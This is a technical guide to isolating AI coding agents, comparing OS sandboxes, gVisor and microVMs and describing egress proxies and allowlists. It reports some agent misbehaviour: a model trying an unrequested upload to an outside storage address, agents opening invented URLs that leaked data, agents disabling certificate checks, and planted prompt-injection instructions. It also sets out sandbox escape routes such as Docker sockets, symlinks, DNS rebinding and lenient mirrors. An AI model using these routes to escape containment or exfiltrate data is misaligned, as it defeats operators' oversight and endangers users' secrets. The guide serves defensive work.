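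Blocking the whole home directory can break tools installed there. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, written by the software firm makandra for its own developers, restores access to folders such as `~/.nvm`, which holds versions of the JavaScript runtime Node.js. The developer in the running example may need to do the same for Python. The new package should go into a folder inside the project, since commands cannot write to the usual locations in the home directory.

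Codex can do the same with permission profiles, a beta feature that combines file and network rules under one name. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* blocks reads of the whole disk except the project and a minimal set of system folders that common tools need. This is stricter than the Claude Code example, which leaves files outside the home directory readable.

Profiles can also block files by pattern, such as every file ending in `.env`, where secrets are often stored. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user sets how many folders deep it looks. A secret below that depth could remain readable, so naming known files directly is safer.

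### What the agent sees after a refusal

When the operating system blocks an action, the model usually receives an ordinary error message. In Claude Code, a Git command that tries to replace a protected file on Linux fails with a message ending in "Read-only file system". A blocked network connection may produce "Operation not permitted" on macOS or "Network is unreachable" on Linux. Either system may instead report that it could not find the server's address.

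Some of these messages look the same as those from a real fault. An agent that cannot tell the difference may waste time trying to repair a network that isn't broken, or look for another route to the same file. When Claude Code's proxy refuses a network request, Claude Code reduces the confusion by naming the blocked host in the command's result. On macOS, Codex sets an environment variable that lets programs detect the sandbox.

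If the developer has turned off retries outside the sandbox, the agent has to find a solution within the limits or report that it is stuck.

### Local services that can act for a command

Programs on the same machine often communicate through Unix sockets, connection points that usually appear as files. Docker's background service accepts instructions through one of these sockets and normally runs with administrator rights. A sandboxed command that can reach the socket can therefore have Docker do things it could not do itself. Anthropic warns that this effectively gives the command access to the host system.

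Claude Code on Linux blocks Unix sockets only if the optional seccomp filter is installed, so developers who rely on the sandbox should install it. The filter also matters on WSL2, where Linux commands launch Windows programs through a socket and those programs run outside the sandbox. Users can also choose to allow the sockets, and makandra's configuration allows all of them, which weakens an otherwise strict policy. When its network proxy is on, Codex allows only the Unix sockets that the user lists.

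macOS has a similar problem with Apple Events, the messages that one application uses to control another. Claude Code's sandbox blocks them by default, which breaks some browser logins. Allowing them lets a sandboxed command start other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt.

Besides build scripts and Git hooks, a command can affect outside programs through shell start-up files and folders of installed programs. If a user gives the sandbox write access to either, a command can plant code there that runs later with the user's full rights.

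### Running the sandbox inside a container

A developer might reasonably want both a container around the whole agent and a sandbox around each command, because the inner sandbox could protect the agent's settings from code in the Python package. But bubblewrap needs kernel features that containers often block.

Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting lets its sandbox run inside a container by reusing the container's existing information about running processes instead of creating a private view. Sandboxed commands can then see details of other processes in the container. Anthropic says the setting considerably weakens security and recommends it only when the container already provides enough isolation. For Codex, OpenAI suggests either giving the container the extra privileges that bubblewrap needs or turning off the inner sandbox and relying on the container.

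Giving the container extra privileges strengthens the sandbox inside it but may weaken the container's own boundary. In the running example, the container's boundary matters more because the cloud credentials and the real API keys are outside it. If the developer cannot have both at full strength, it makes sense to keep the container strict and accept a weaker inner sandbox. A virtual machine avoids most of this conflict because it has its own kernel.

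Bubblewrap needs to create user namespaces, but Ubuntu 24.04 stops most programs from doing so because these namespaces have given attackers a way to reach flaws in the kernel. Both companies describe how to make an exception for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI also gives a command, meant as a last resort, that lifts the restriction for every program.

### Tools that fail inside the sandbox

Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does Watchman, a program that watches files for changes. On macOS, some command-line tools for cloud services fail when they try to verify encrypted connections. Many database programs cannot connect to a remote server because they ignore the proxy settings.

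On Linux, a sandboxed command also has its own private `localhost`, the address a machine uses to reach itself. If the failing test in the running example needs a database already running on the laptop, the test won't be able to reach it. A command can reach servers it starts itself, so the test command could start a temporary database, which is safer than running the test outside the sandbox.

### The shared kernel

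All these controls depend on a kernel that the sandboxed command shares with the rest of the machine. A flaw in how the kernel handles a system call could let the command bypass every file and network rule. Seccomp reduces the number of system calls an attacker can use, but developer tools need too many for a very short list of permitted calls to be practical.

Anthropic cautions in its documentation that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". Microsoft notes that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and it plans to add microVMs to MXC as a stronger option for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside. The package installation in the running example runs such code.

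## Giving the agent a separate kernel

The Python package in the running example brings its author's code onto the developer's machine, and in an ordinary container that code shares the host's kernel. A process that exploits a flaw to take control of the kernel can escape its container and reach every other container on the machine. *Aquifer* (2026) points out that on a server with many customers, one such flaw can compromise every customer.

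These flaws keep turning up. In May, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warned in the security bulletin *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) of a Linux flaw that could let a local user gain higher privileges. A week later, AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) gave patching times for a class of such flaws. Amazon does not rely on containers to keep its cloud customers apart. After flaws were found in runc, a program that many systems use to start containers, AWS wrote in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it "does not consider containers a security boundary".

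Seccomp filters reduce the number of system calls an agent's programs can make to the host kernel, but only so far, because ordinary software needs many of them. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) note that a trivial Linux program needs only 15 calls, but cite a count of 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation. Blocking the rare calls still helps, because the less-used parts of the kernel probably contain more of its bugs. gVisor and microVMs avoid the choice between a strict filter and working developer tools by giving the agent's programs a different kernel to call.

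### gVisor and the path of a system call

gVisor is an open-source program, originally from Google, that does a kernel's job while running as an ordinary process. Its main component, the Sentry, reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and networking in the programming language Go. Programs in the sandbox deal with the Sentry as if it were Linux. To the host, the Sentry is one more process, and one with very few rights.

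Suppose the agent runs the failing test and Python makes a system call to get its own process number. gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry, which looks up the number in its own process table and returns it without needing to call the host. If Python then waits for output from another program in the sandbox, the Sentry may make a host system call of its own to pause until the output arrives. gVisor's developers explain that the Sentry's calls don't correspond one-to-one with those of the sandboxed programs.

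Unless a setting called directfs is on, the Sentry cannot open files on the host, so it sends any request to open a project file to a companion process called the Gofer, which has slightly more rights. The Gofer opens the file and can pass back a handle, which the Sentry uses to read and write the file.

gVisor's *Security Model* lists what still reaches the host:

- messages to the Gofer, and reads and writes on the files it hands over
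- a small set of system calls for chores such as timers, signals and synchronisation
- network packets, through a virtual network card

Two settings widen this list, so operators should check whether either is on. Host networking lets the Sentry create network connections directly on the host, and directfs lets it open files itself.

An attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry first and then exploit the host's kernel through the few system calls the Sentry can still make. The two kernels share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to work on both. But a program can't use any Linux feature the Sentry lacks, and intercepting its calls slows it down.

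### Tencent's compatibility test

The Chinese technology company Tencent uses gVisor to sandbox agents during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in real software projects and learns from the results. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that the company runs millions of these sandboxes a day. They preferred gVisor to microVMs partly because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas they say microVMs need physical servers.

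To find out what gVisor would break, the engineers ran 74,379 test cases from ten datasets, once in an ordinary container and once under gVisor. They set aside differences caused by noise. AI agents then read the logs and source code for the remaining gVisor failures and proposed causes. The engineers reviewed more than 100 representative cases in depth.

In ordinary containers, 86.78% of the cases passed. Under gVisor, 85.18% passed at first and 86.91% after fixes. The initial drop was much larger on one dataset, where the pass rate fell from 27.73% in ordinary containers to 20.49% under gVisor, then recovered to 26.81% after the fixes.

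gVisor caused some of the failures. It changed a value that Linux leaves alone when a program waits for input, which sent the terminal program tmux into an endless loop that used 96.6% of a processor core. It also lacked a system call for copying part of a file, as well as several system information files that programs expect. Other failures originated outside gVisor. An Android build often failed because one part deleted a folder while another was still writing to it. The same build failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container, though gVisor's slower system calls made the collision more likely.

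gVisor's final lead of 0.13 percentage points over Linux could easily come from tests that pass or fail by chance, so it doesn't show that gVisor runs Linux software better than Linux does. The final figures also somewhat overstate how well gVisor would run new projects, because the engineers fixed the faults these cases had exposed and then reran the same cases. The initial gap of 1.6 points is a more cautious estimate for unfamiliar software, although gVisor has since adopted more than ten of Tencent's fixes. The tests did not include attacks on gVisor.

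### MicroVMs: a real kernel on simulated hardware

A microVM runs a real Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, using hardware virtualisation. This is a processor feature that lets the guest kernel run directly on the chip while confining it to its own memory. When the guest attempts certain operations, such as using a device, the processor stops it and returns control to the host. On a Linux host, a part of the kernel called KVM then takes over and passes device requests to the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that simulates devices such as disks and network cards.

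When Python opens a file inside a microVM, the guest kernel handles the system call and finds the file in its own file system. If the data is not yet in memory, the guest kernel requests a numbered block from its simulated disk, and the monitor reads that block from a disk image on the host. The host kernel never receives Python's system call, so code running in Python can't directly exploit a flaw in how the host kernel handles such calls.

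An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to get through KVM or the monitor, so it helps if the monitor is small. QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 simulated devices when Agache and colleagues compared it with Firecracker. Firecracker, which Amazon built for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs, had about 50,000 lines and simulated only a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. Amazon left out folder sharing because it would have let attackers in the guest reach the host kernel's file-system code, which is large and complex.

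Firecracker also runs each microVM in a separate monitor process, which it confines with namespaces and seccomp. In the 2020 design, a compromised monitor could use only 24 system calls and 30 device-control commands. KVM remains exposed, and it added about 120,000 lines to the host's kernel.

Kubernetes runs containers across many servers, in groups called pods. Kata Containers gives each pod its own virtual machine and guest kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends either Kata or gVisor for agent-generated code, and an operator can select either one in a pod's settings. Kata works with several monitors, including QEMU and Firecracker, so an operator who wants a small set of devices should check which monitor Kata is using.

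Docker Sandboxes runs a coding agent in a microVM on the developer's own computer. As of December 2026, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent can act as administrator inside the microVM because the protection is at the microVM's boundary. The microVM has its own copy of Docker's background service, so the agent can build and run containers without access to the host's Docker socket.

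On a Mac, even ordinary Linux containers need a virtual machine to supply a Linux kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) notes that several container-based agent sandboxes run on macOS only inside a virtual machine from a product such as Docker Desktop. An attack on the containers' kernel would therefore reach that virtual machine before macOS, but it could still affect every other container in the virtual machine.

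### Start-up time, memory and slowdown

Amazon originally reported that a Firecracker microVM started in under 125 milliseconds and used about 3 MB of extra memory. Agache and colleagues tested version 0.20.0 on a 48-core server with 384 GB of memory. They used a stripped-down Linux kernel and, for the start-up tests, no network. Adding a network card increased start-up time by about 20 milliseconds, and using Ubuntu's standard kernel increased it by 900 milliseconds.

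*Nanvix* (2026) measured the time from sending a web request, with nothing yet running, to receiving the answer, which is closer to what a user would notice. The test used Firecracker 1.12.0 and a May 2025 version of gVisor on a 20-core server with 32 GB of memory, and started each option 1,000 times.

| Environment | Median time to first answer | Time within which 99% of starts answered |
|---|---|---|
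| Ordinary process | 3 ms | 19 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms |
| Firecracker, started from scratch | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms |

A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine's memory, which the host can restore instead of starting the kernel again. It can also contain software that has already loaded, which saves time because sandboxes are slow to load the libraries and data that agents need (*Readie*, 2026).

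gVisor's faster start from scratch did not help it under load. When the *Nanvix* researchers replayed real cloud traffic and started a new sandbox for every request, gVisor sustained about 9 requests per second and Firecracker about 43. They were promoting a rival design and raised the load in large steps, so the exact ratio means little. It is still a good reason for a busy service to test bursts of requests as well as single starts.

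The 3 MB covers only the monitor, which is a small part of an agent's memory use. The guest kernel, the agent and its tools need memory too. In *Tide*, Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) found that an agent's microVM sits nearly idle while waiting for the model, then suddenly needs memory when a tool runs, and the host often doesn't get that memory back afterwards. Their method for reclaiming it cut the memory held during six tasks by 34–45%, depending on the agent software, and made the agents' work take 1–5% longer.

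The slowdown after start-up depends on what the program does. In the 2020 tests, Firecracker reached about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and carried about 15 gigabits per second of network traffic, compared with 44 on the host. Amazon expected to improve both. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, programs that mostly compute lose little speed under gVisor, while those that use the disk or network heavily lose more. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20–40%. The model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the extra connection time. The slowdown could be more noticeable in a test suite that opens thousands of files.

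Separate kernels can also keep one customer's programs from slowing down another's. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program alongside up to seven others that kept requesting memory. The first program slowed down in an ordinary container but not in Firecracker, where the guest kernel managed memory it already had.

### What a separate kernel does not cover

#### Shared folders and links

A separate kernel does not protect files that the host deliberately shares. Docker Sandboxes offers three ways to handle the developer's project folder. A direct mount lets the agent read and change the folder. Clone mode gives the agent its own copy to edit but also lets it read the original, including files that Git ignores, such as a `.env` file containing passwords. A mountless sandbox receives no project folder from the host. For local sessions, Anthropic's Cowork can share a folder as read-only,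 writable, or writable without deletion. The last option helps against accidental deletion, but the agent can still ruin a file by writing to it.

A symbolic link, a small file that points to another path, can give an agent access to files outside the shared folder. This can happen when the software checks a path before following the links in it. Anthropic's engineers advise resolving links first and then checking the resulting path. Docker's sandboxes do not follow symbolic links that lead outside the shared folder.

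Hard links are more awkward because a hard link is a second name for the same file, so there is no other path to resolve. Docker warns that if a file in a directly mounted project is hard-linked to a file elsewhere, the agent can read and change that file despite Docker's file-access rules. In clone mode, the agent can still read the file but cannot change it.

#### Network access and the clipboard

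A program in a microVM can still send data anywhere the network rules allow. Programs in a local Docker sandbox can also write text to the host's clipboard, so Docker tells users to check what they paste after running untrusted code.

#### Flaws in the isolation software

The monitor can also have flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* describes a bug in several Firecracker versions that could let an administrator inside the microVM crash the monitor or, under further conditions, possibly run code on the host. Amazon said none of its services were affected. The bug was in support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. The 2020 design had deliberately left PCI out. Operators should update the monitor as promptly as the kernel and check what new versions add.

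Flaws in the software that starts containers can also undermine the separation. AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (2026) reported five flaws in containerd, a widely used program of this kind. One could let an attacker on a shared server tamper with stored container images and so run code in another pod. A separate kernel gives little protection against this, because the pod starts with the attacker's code already inside.

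#### Leaks through shared hardware

Programs on the same processor can sometimes infer each other's secrets from timing. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine alone prevents this. For services with many customers, Agache and colleagues recommend several host settings, including turning off hyper-threading, the feature that lets two programs share a processor core.

### Choosing among the four kinds of isolation

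Researchers and developers disagree about whether gVisor is weaker than a virtual machine. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks it lower because it relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's developers reply that code for simulating devices can be more complex than a simple system call, so using virtualisation hardware does not necessarily make a sandbox stronger. Both sides argue from design and do not count successful escapes. Firecracker also relies on the host's kernel, through KVM, so that reliance alone does not show that gVisor is weaker. Even so, a microVM with few devices is the better default for hostile code when the operator can run one, because it exposes a narrow interface and enforces it with hardware.

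Prasakis considers it an open question how a microVM compares with Seatbelt, Apple's operating-system sandbox, which shares the host's kernel but enforces detailed rules there. The answer depends on the threat. A microVM protects clearly better against kernel flaws, but a strict Seatbelt profile may protect personal files better than a microVM with the whole home directory shared into it.

In the table below, a hardened container runs without administrator rights, cannot change its system files, and has limits on system calls, memory and processor time.

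| Isolation | Who wrote the code | Do customers share hardware? | Workload | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The developer or trusted colleagues | No | Quick commands that use local tools | Low: few secrets on the machine |
| Hardened container | The organisation, with packages it has reviewed | No | Routine Linux builds and tests | Moderate: little else on the host |
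| gVisor | Strangers or a model | Yes, with a separate sandbox for each customer | Mostly computation, or hosts that cannot run microVMs | High |
| MicroVM | Strangers or a model, possibly hostile | Yes, with a separate microVM for each customer | Software that needs a full Linux kernel or its own Docker | Very high: other customers' data or valuable credentials |

If the columns point to different rows, the damage a breach could do should usually decide which row to use. A developer may trust every line of a project and still need a microVM if the machine running it can reach a company's production systems.

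In the running example, the package contains a stranger's code and the laptop holds cloud credentials, so a microVM is sensible. The task will probably take minutes, so an extra second at the start hardly matters. Clone mode suits the task unless the project folder contains untracked secrets. In that case, a mountless sandbox is safer, and the agent can download the repository from the hosting service, which the task has to reach anyway. On a Linux laptop that cannot run virtual machines, gVisor is the next best option if the test passes under it.

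Suppose a company offers the same agent as a service to thousands of customers. An escape could expose other customers' code, so each task should run in its own microVM, which the company deletes afterwards. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker in this way, with one virtual machine per job. Starting each microVM from a snapshot would save time, but the company needs to take the snapshot before any customer's data or keys enter the machine.

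If the company can rent only virtual machines that do not support microVMs, it can give each customer a separate virtual machine and run each task under gVisor inside it. Lambda's first version had a similar layout, with ordinary containers instead of gVisor. Amazon had trouble filling fixed-size virtual machines efficiently, so the company renting them would probably pay for some idle capacity.

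## Blocking the network except through a proxy

An operator who has chosen a microVM still has to decide what it can reach over the network. The safest starting point is to block all traffic. The operator then opens one route through an egress proxy and lists the destinations the proxy may contact. This approach is called default deny.

The alternative, a list of forbidden destinations, blocks only addresses that somebody thought of in advance, and models sometimes invent addresses. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (November 2026) describes a case published by the AI company Cohere. Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write a rule to detect suspicious downloads. Without being asked, the model tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud. The upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet.

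Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls and could not tell whether it was deliberate or a leftover from training. Cohere sells competing models, but it published the record of the run. The network block worked without anyone needing to answer that question or know the address beforehand.

### Why proxy settings alone enforce nothing

Many programs read a proxy's address from their environment variables, which are named settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. For example, if `HTTPS_PROXY` is set to a proxy's address, the Python package installer pip sends its encrypted web requests through that proxy.

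A program can ignore the proxy environment variables and try to connect directly. Some programs do this because they don't support proxies, and a malicious program can do it on purpose. OpenAI dropped its Windows prototype for this reason. The variables are still useful for telling cooperative programs where the proxy is, but the operator also has to remove every other route to the network.

### How the proxy becomes the only route

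On Linux, Claude Code and Codex remove the other routes with a network namespace, which leaves a sandboxed command with only its private `localhost`. The proxy runs outside the namespace with normal network access, and a Unix socket connects the two sides. The socket appears as a file, so sandboxed processes can use it without sharing a network with the proxy. Anthropic designed Claude Code's sandbox to let commands reach the internet only through this kind of socket.

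Most tools are built to reach a proxy at a network address, not at a file. A small relay inside the sandbox therefore listens on `localhost` and copies traffic to the socket, and the environment variables point to the relay. Mintlify's guide describes this kind of relay in Codex. Once the relay is running, Codex uses seccomp to stop commands from creating new sockets that might connect to other local services.

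On macOS, which has no network namespaces, the Seatbelt profile blocks all network connections except those to the proxy. For a container or virtual machine, the operator can put it on a private network where the proxy is the only other machine, or set firewall rules on the host. Some firewall rules fail without warning, so the operator has to test them.

Codex has separate switches for network access and for the proxy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains how they combine:

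| Network access | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | No network |
| On | Off | Unrestricted direct access |
| On | On | Only the destinations that the rules permit |

If a developer turns on network access to install one package but doesn't also turn on the proxy, every command can reach the whole internet. Similarly, a newer permission profile that enables the network but contains no domain rules gives full access.

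### One HTTPS request, step by step

Suppose pip needs information from `pypi.org`, the Python package index. It uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic.

1. pip reads `HTTPS_PROXY` and connects to the relay on `localhost`.
2. It sends a short unencrypted message asking for a connection to `pypi.org`. The relay passes this through the Unix socket to the proxy.
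3. The proxy compares the name with its rules. It refuses a name that is not on the list, or, in Claude Code, may first ask the user.
4. The proxy looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. Codex also checks what kind of address comes back.
5. The proxy connects to that address and tells pip that the connection is ready.
6. pip and `pypi.org` set up encryption between themselves, and the proxy copies the encrypted data in both directions.

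The proxy looks up the domain name outside the sandbox. Without a proxy, pip would have to look up the name itself, and allowing this would open a second way out of the sandbox, because lookups can also carry data. Some tools leave that route open. When Willison wrote about httpjail, a program that filters an agent's web traffic, in September 2025, it allowed all DNS lookups by default and blocked all other traffic that was not HTTP or HTTPS.

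The proxy in this example can detect which hostname pip requested and how much data passes, but it cannot read the data. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* described the same limit for Claude Code's built-in proxy. Allowing a domain therefore allows every page, account and upload form on it, unless the operator uses a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

### Rules for names and private addresses

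Codex's proxy accepts four kinds of rule for permitted destinations:

| Rule | What it permits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | That name only | `api.example.com` |
| `*.example.com` | Subdomains, such as `api.example.com` | `example.com` itself |
| `**.example.com` | `example.com` and its subdomains | All other domains |
| `*` | Any public destination | Anything with a deny rule |

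An exact domain name is usually the best choice, because a wildcard also permits subdomains the operator has never looked at, including any the domain's owner adds later.

A deny rule always overrides an allow rule, so it keeps a domain blocked even if a wildcard or a later rule would allow it. This makes deny rules useful even on a list that already refuses everything it doesn't allow. OpenAI (2026) described how its staff use Codex and gave a sample policy that permits `*.openai.com` and a Microsoft login address, and blocks `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. The policy requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

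By default, the proxy also blocks addresses on the machine itself and on private networks, such as those in homes and offices. Services at these addresses often accept requests from any program that can reach them. On many cloud servers, for example, programs can get the server's credentials from a special local address. Wildcards do not unblock these addresses, so a developer who needs one local service has to list `localhost` or its exact numerical address.

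Codex blocks a connection to a permitted hostname if the name resolves to a private address. Enabling `allow_local_binding` disables this protection. OpenAI's sample policy enables the setting so that Codex can work with `localhost`, but a team that needs only one local service would be safer listing that service than copying the policy.

### Why a permitted name can lead somewhere else

A proxy rule specifies a domain name, but the connection goes to a numerical address, which the domain's owner can change at any time. In an attack called DNS rebinding, an attacker who controls a domain points its name to a machine inside the operator's private network after the proxy has approved the name.

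Codex looks up each name before allowing the connection. It blocks the request if the lookup fails, takes too long or returns an address that is not public. This blocks names that already point to a private address, but a name's address might still change between the check and the connection. OpenAI says that preventing this completely would require tying the connection to the address the proxy checked.

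A short allowlist makes the attack much harder, because the attacker would need to control the DNS records of a listed domain. In the running example, the listed domains belong to the model provider, the hosting service and the Python index. If the list contains `*`, the attacker can use any domain they register, so the lookup check matters far more.

OpenAI advises operators who face hostile DNS to also enforce limits at a lower layer. A firewall outside the sandbox checks the actual IP address of each connection, so it can block private addresses regardless of the hostname requested. On the developer's laptop, a firewall rule could stop the proxy from contacting anything on the home or office network except the DNS server it needs.

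A firewall that filters by IP address does not replace the proxy's check on domain names, because many websites share an address and the addresses change. OpenAI publishes an example container for Codex with a firewall built from an allowlist, which it calls a starting point. It advises users to refresh the addresses as DNS records expire, or to use a firewall that tracks DNS changes itself. Otherwise, the firewall may block a service that has moved, or keep permitting an address that now belongs to someone else.

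### Downloading packages before the agent starts

The agent needs access to fewer internet destinations if the downloads happen before it starts. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the cloud version of Codex first copies the repository into a container and runs a setup script with internet access and any secrets the user has configured for it. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, with no internet access unless the user has enabled it. The Chinese edition of OpenAI's documentation still described the same network defaults in September 2026.

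This suits the running example well, because the setup script installs the Python package and the agent can then edit the code and run the test offline. When the agent finishes, Codex shows the changes, and the user can choose to send them to the hosting service. If the model follows the planted instruction, its commands cannot reach the outsider's server.

A malicious package is most dangerous during setup, when its installer has both internet access and secrets. The developer should give the setup script only the secrets it needs for downloading. The script also must not save a secret to a file, because removing the secret from the environment would leave that copy behind.

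Ordinary environment variables, unlike secrets, last for the whole task, so the agent can read an API key stored in one. Codex also caches the result of setup for up to 12 hours, and on business plans it shares that cache with everyone who uses the same environment. A bad package installed during setup could affect later tasks and other people's work.

### Package mirrors and preset lists

Two phases work when the developer knows which packages the task needs. In *Randomly blocked Internet Access in Codex despite unrestricted-Access Setting*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user explains that they gave Codex unrestricted access because they let it choose packages as it works. A safer solution is a package mirror, a server run by the operator that holds copies of packages. The agent can install from it at any time, and the sandbox needs only one destination for packages.

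The mirror stays reachable while the agent works, so its flaws matter. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (2026) warns that an agent could use a vulnerable package proxy on the allowlist to get past the network limits. The risk is greater if the mirror fetches packages from the internet on request, because it then has the internet access that the sandbox lacks. A mirror with a fixed set of packages and no internet connection is safer, but someone has to add each new package. If the packages are known in advance, the two-phase design is better because it leaves no route open while the agent works.

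Codex cloud also offers a preset allowlist called "Common dependencies" for users who enable internet access. In *Codex agent internet access*, Willison counted 71 domains on it in June 2025 and noted that any of them might provide a way to send data out. The list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* includes `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`, which offer far more than packages. PromptArmor, a security company, reports in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that attacks demonstrated against the preset still work. Codex also offers an empty list, which is a better starting point for a developer who knows what the task needs.

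GitHub chose a more open default for its coding agent, Copilot. As of August 2026, a firewall limits the agent's internet access, but a recommended allowlist is on from the start. This avoids many failed installations but lets the agent reach more destinations while it works.

### Cached and live web search

An agent's search tool can reach the web even when its commands cannot. By default, Codex's search tool returns cached results from an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains. In live mode, it fetches the current pages. The user can also turn search off.

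Fetching a live page sends a request to the site's operator, and the requested address can contain data. InsiderLLM describes one project whose agent opened 11 invented web addresses, one of which included a fragment of the page it was working on. Reading a cached page sends no request to the site, which prevents this leak. It also gives an attacker less chance to show the agent a page written specifically for it. Cached pages can still contain prompt injections, and OpenAI tells users to treat them as untrusted. They may also be out of date.

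Codex switches to live search by default when the user gives it full access to the machine, so users who want cached results need to set that mode explicitly. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff allows only cached search.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises setting network limits for each tool according to where its connection runs, because the sandbox's allowlist does not restrict local MCP servers that run outside the sandbox.

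### The destination list for the running example

The developer has put the whole agent in a microVM, so the loop must be able to reach the model provider from inside. If the provider is OpenAI and the hosting service is GitHub, the proxy's allowlist needs four names:

| Entry | Why the task needs it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `api.openai.com` | The loop sends the conversation to the model | Data sent to someone else's account with the provider |
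| `github.com` | Git downloads the repository and pushes the fix | Uploads to other people's repositories |
| `pypi.org` | pip finds the package and its versions | Data hidden in requests |
| `files.pythonhosted.org` | pip downloads the package's files | Data hidden in requests |

The Python Package Index needs two allowlist entries because it stores package files on a separate domain. The Codex error message quoted in the forum thread about blocked installations includes both domains.

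All four entries are exact names. `*.github.com` would also allow GitHub's site for sharing snippets of text, and `*.pypi.org` would also allow the address that developers use to publish packages. The task doesn't need either of these, or web search, the cloud provider or private addresses, so the developer leaves them all blocked. Git should use HTTPS because its other common method, SSH, doesn't send web requests and may not work through the proxy.

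If the developer installs the package before the agent starts, the two Python entries can go. If the sandbox covered only single commands, `api.openai.com` could go instead, because the loop would contact the provider from outside. The network part of a Codex permission profile for that case would look like this:

```toml
[permissions.fix-test.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.fix-test.network.domains]
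"github.com" = "allow"
"pypi.org" = "allow"
"files.pythonhosted.org" = "allow"
```

### Common faults

A tool that ignores the proxy settings fails even when its destination is on the allowlist. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, a user's tests failed to reach an outside service, with an error that the network was unreachable. Another user replied that web requests from Node.js needed the proxy variable. The fix is to configure the tool to use the proxy, because giving it direct access would also remove the protection for every other program in the sandbox.

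Traffic other than HTTP causes similar confusion. A user who had given Codex broad network permissions tried `ping`, a command that checks whether another machine responds, and concluded from the error that the internet was off. A reply in the thread *Codex: ping: connect: Network is unreachable* suggested testing with a web request instead, because `ping` does not use HTTP. Codex's local proxy also supports SOCKS5, a more general proxy protocol that can carry other kinds of connection, but the tool making the connection must support it too.

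An allowlist can become too broad one approval at a time, which is hard to notice. When a command in Claude Code needs a new domain, the user can allow it once or permanently. A permanent approval may make sense for the current task, but it still applies to later tasks that don't need it. After a few months, a planted instruction could make the agent connect to any domain the user has permanently approved, and nobody may have reviewed the whole list.

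Administrators can set `allowManagedDomainsOnly` in Claude Code so that it refuses every domain outside the organisation's list without asking the user. OpenAI lets its staff approve a type of action for a single session only.

Another approach is to find out which destinations a task needs before writing the list. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes a Microsoft service with an audit mode that records an agent's outgoing calls and an enforced mode that applies the policy. The operator should run the audit on a harmless copy of the project, without real secrets, because the limits do not apply yet. The record may include addresses the agent contacted by mistake or invented, so each destination still needs a reason before it goes on the list.

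## Setting proxy rules for domains, HTTP methods and accounts

The running example's allowlist includes `github.com`, so a proxy that checks only domain names would let the agent push private code to anyone's account there. To stop this, the proxy has to check what each request does and whose account it uses. HTTPS hides both from the proxy because it encrypts traffic between the client and the website with a protocol called TLS.

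### What a proxy can read

TLS termination means decrypting a connection at the proxy so that it can read the request, then encrypting it again for the destination.

| Information | Without TLS termination | With TLS termination |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname the client gives | Visible | Visible |
| Timing and amount of data | Visible | Visible |
| HTTP method, such as GET or POST | Hidden | Visible |
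| Path and query, the rest of the web address | Hidden | Visible |
| Headers, which often carry the API key | Hidden | Visible |
| Body, such as a prompt or an uploaded file | Hidden | Visible |

TLS is designed to stop anyone in the middle from doing this. When pip connects to `pypi.org`, the server presents a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms that the server's key belongs to that name. pip accepts the certificate only if it trusts the authority. A proxy that terminates TLS uses its own authority to issue a certificate for `pypi.org` on demand. pip rejects that certificate unless the operator has added the proxy's authority to the sandbox's trusted list. The proxy also opens a second encrypted connection to the real `pypi.org` and has to check that server's certificate on pip's behalf.

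Adding the authority takes some care because programming languages keep their lists of trusted authorities in different places. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* describes a working setup that needs five environment variables to cover common tools. If the operator misses one, some program fails with a TLS error. Agents readily work around the error by turning off certificate checking. That may not breach the sandbox, but the agent can also leave checking turned off in the code it writes, which may later run without a sandbox.

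Anyone who obtains the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust that authority. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a separate, short-lived authority for each sandbox, with its private key stored outside the sandbox. A developer who runs their own proxy should do the same and add the authority only to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities, never to the laptop's.

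### What decryption costs
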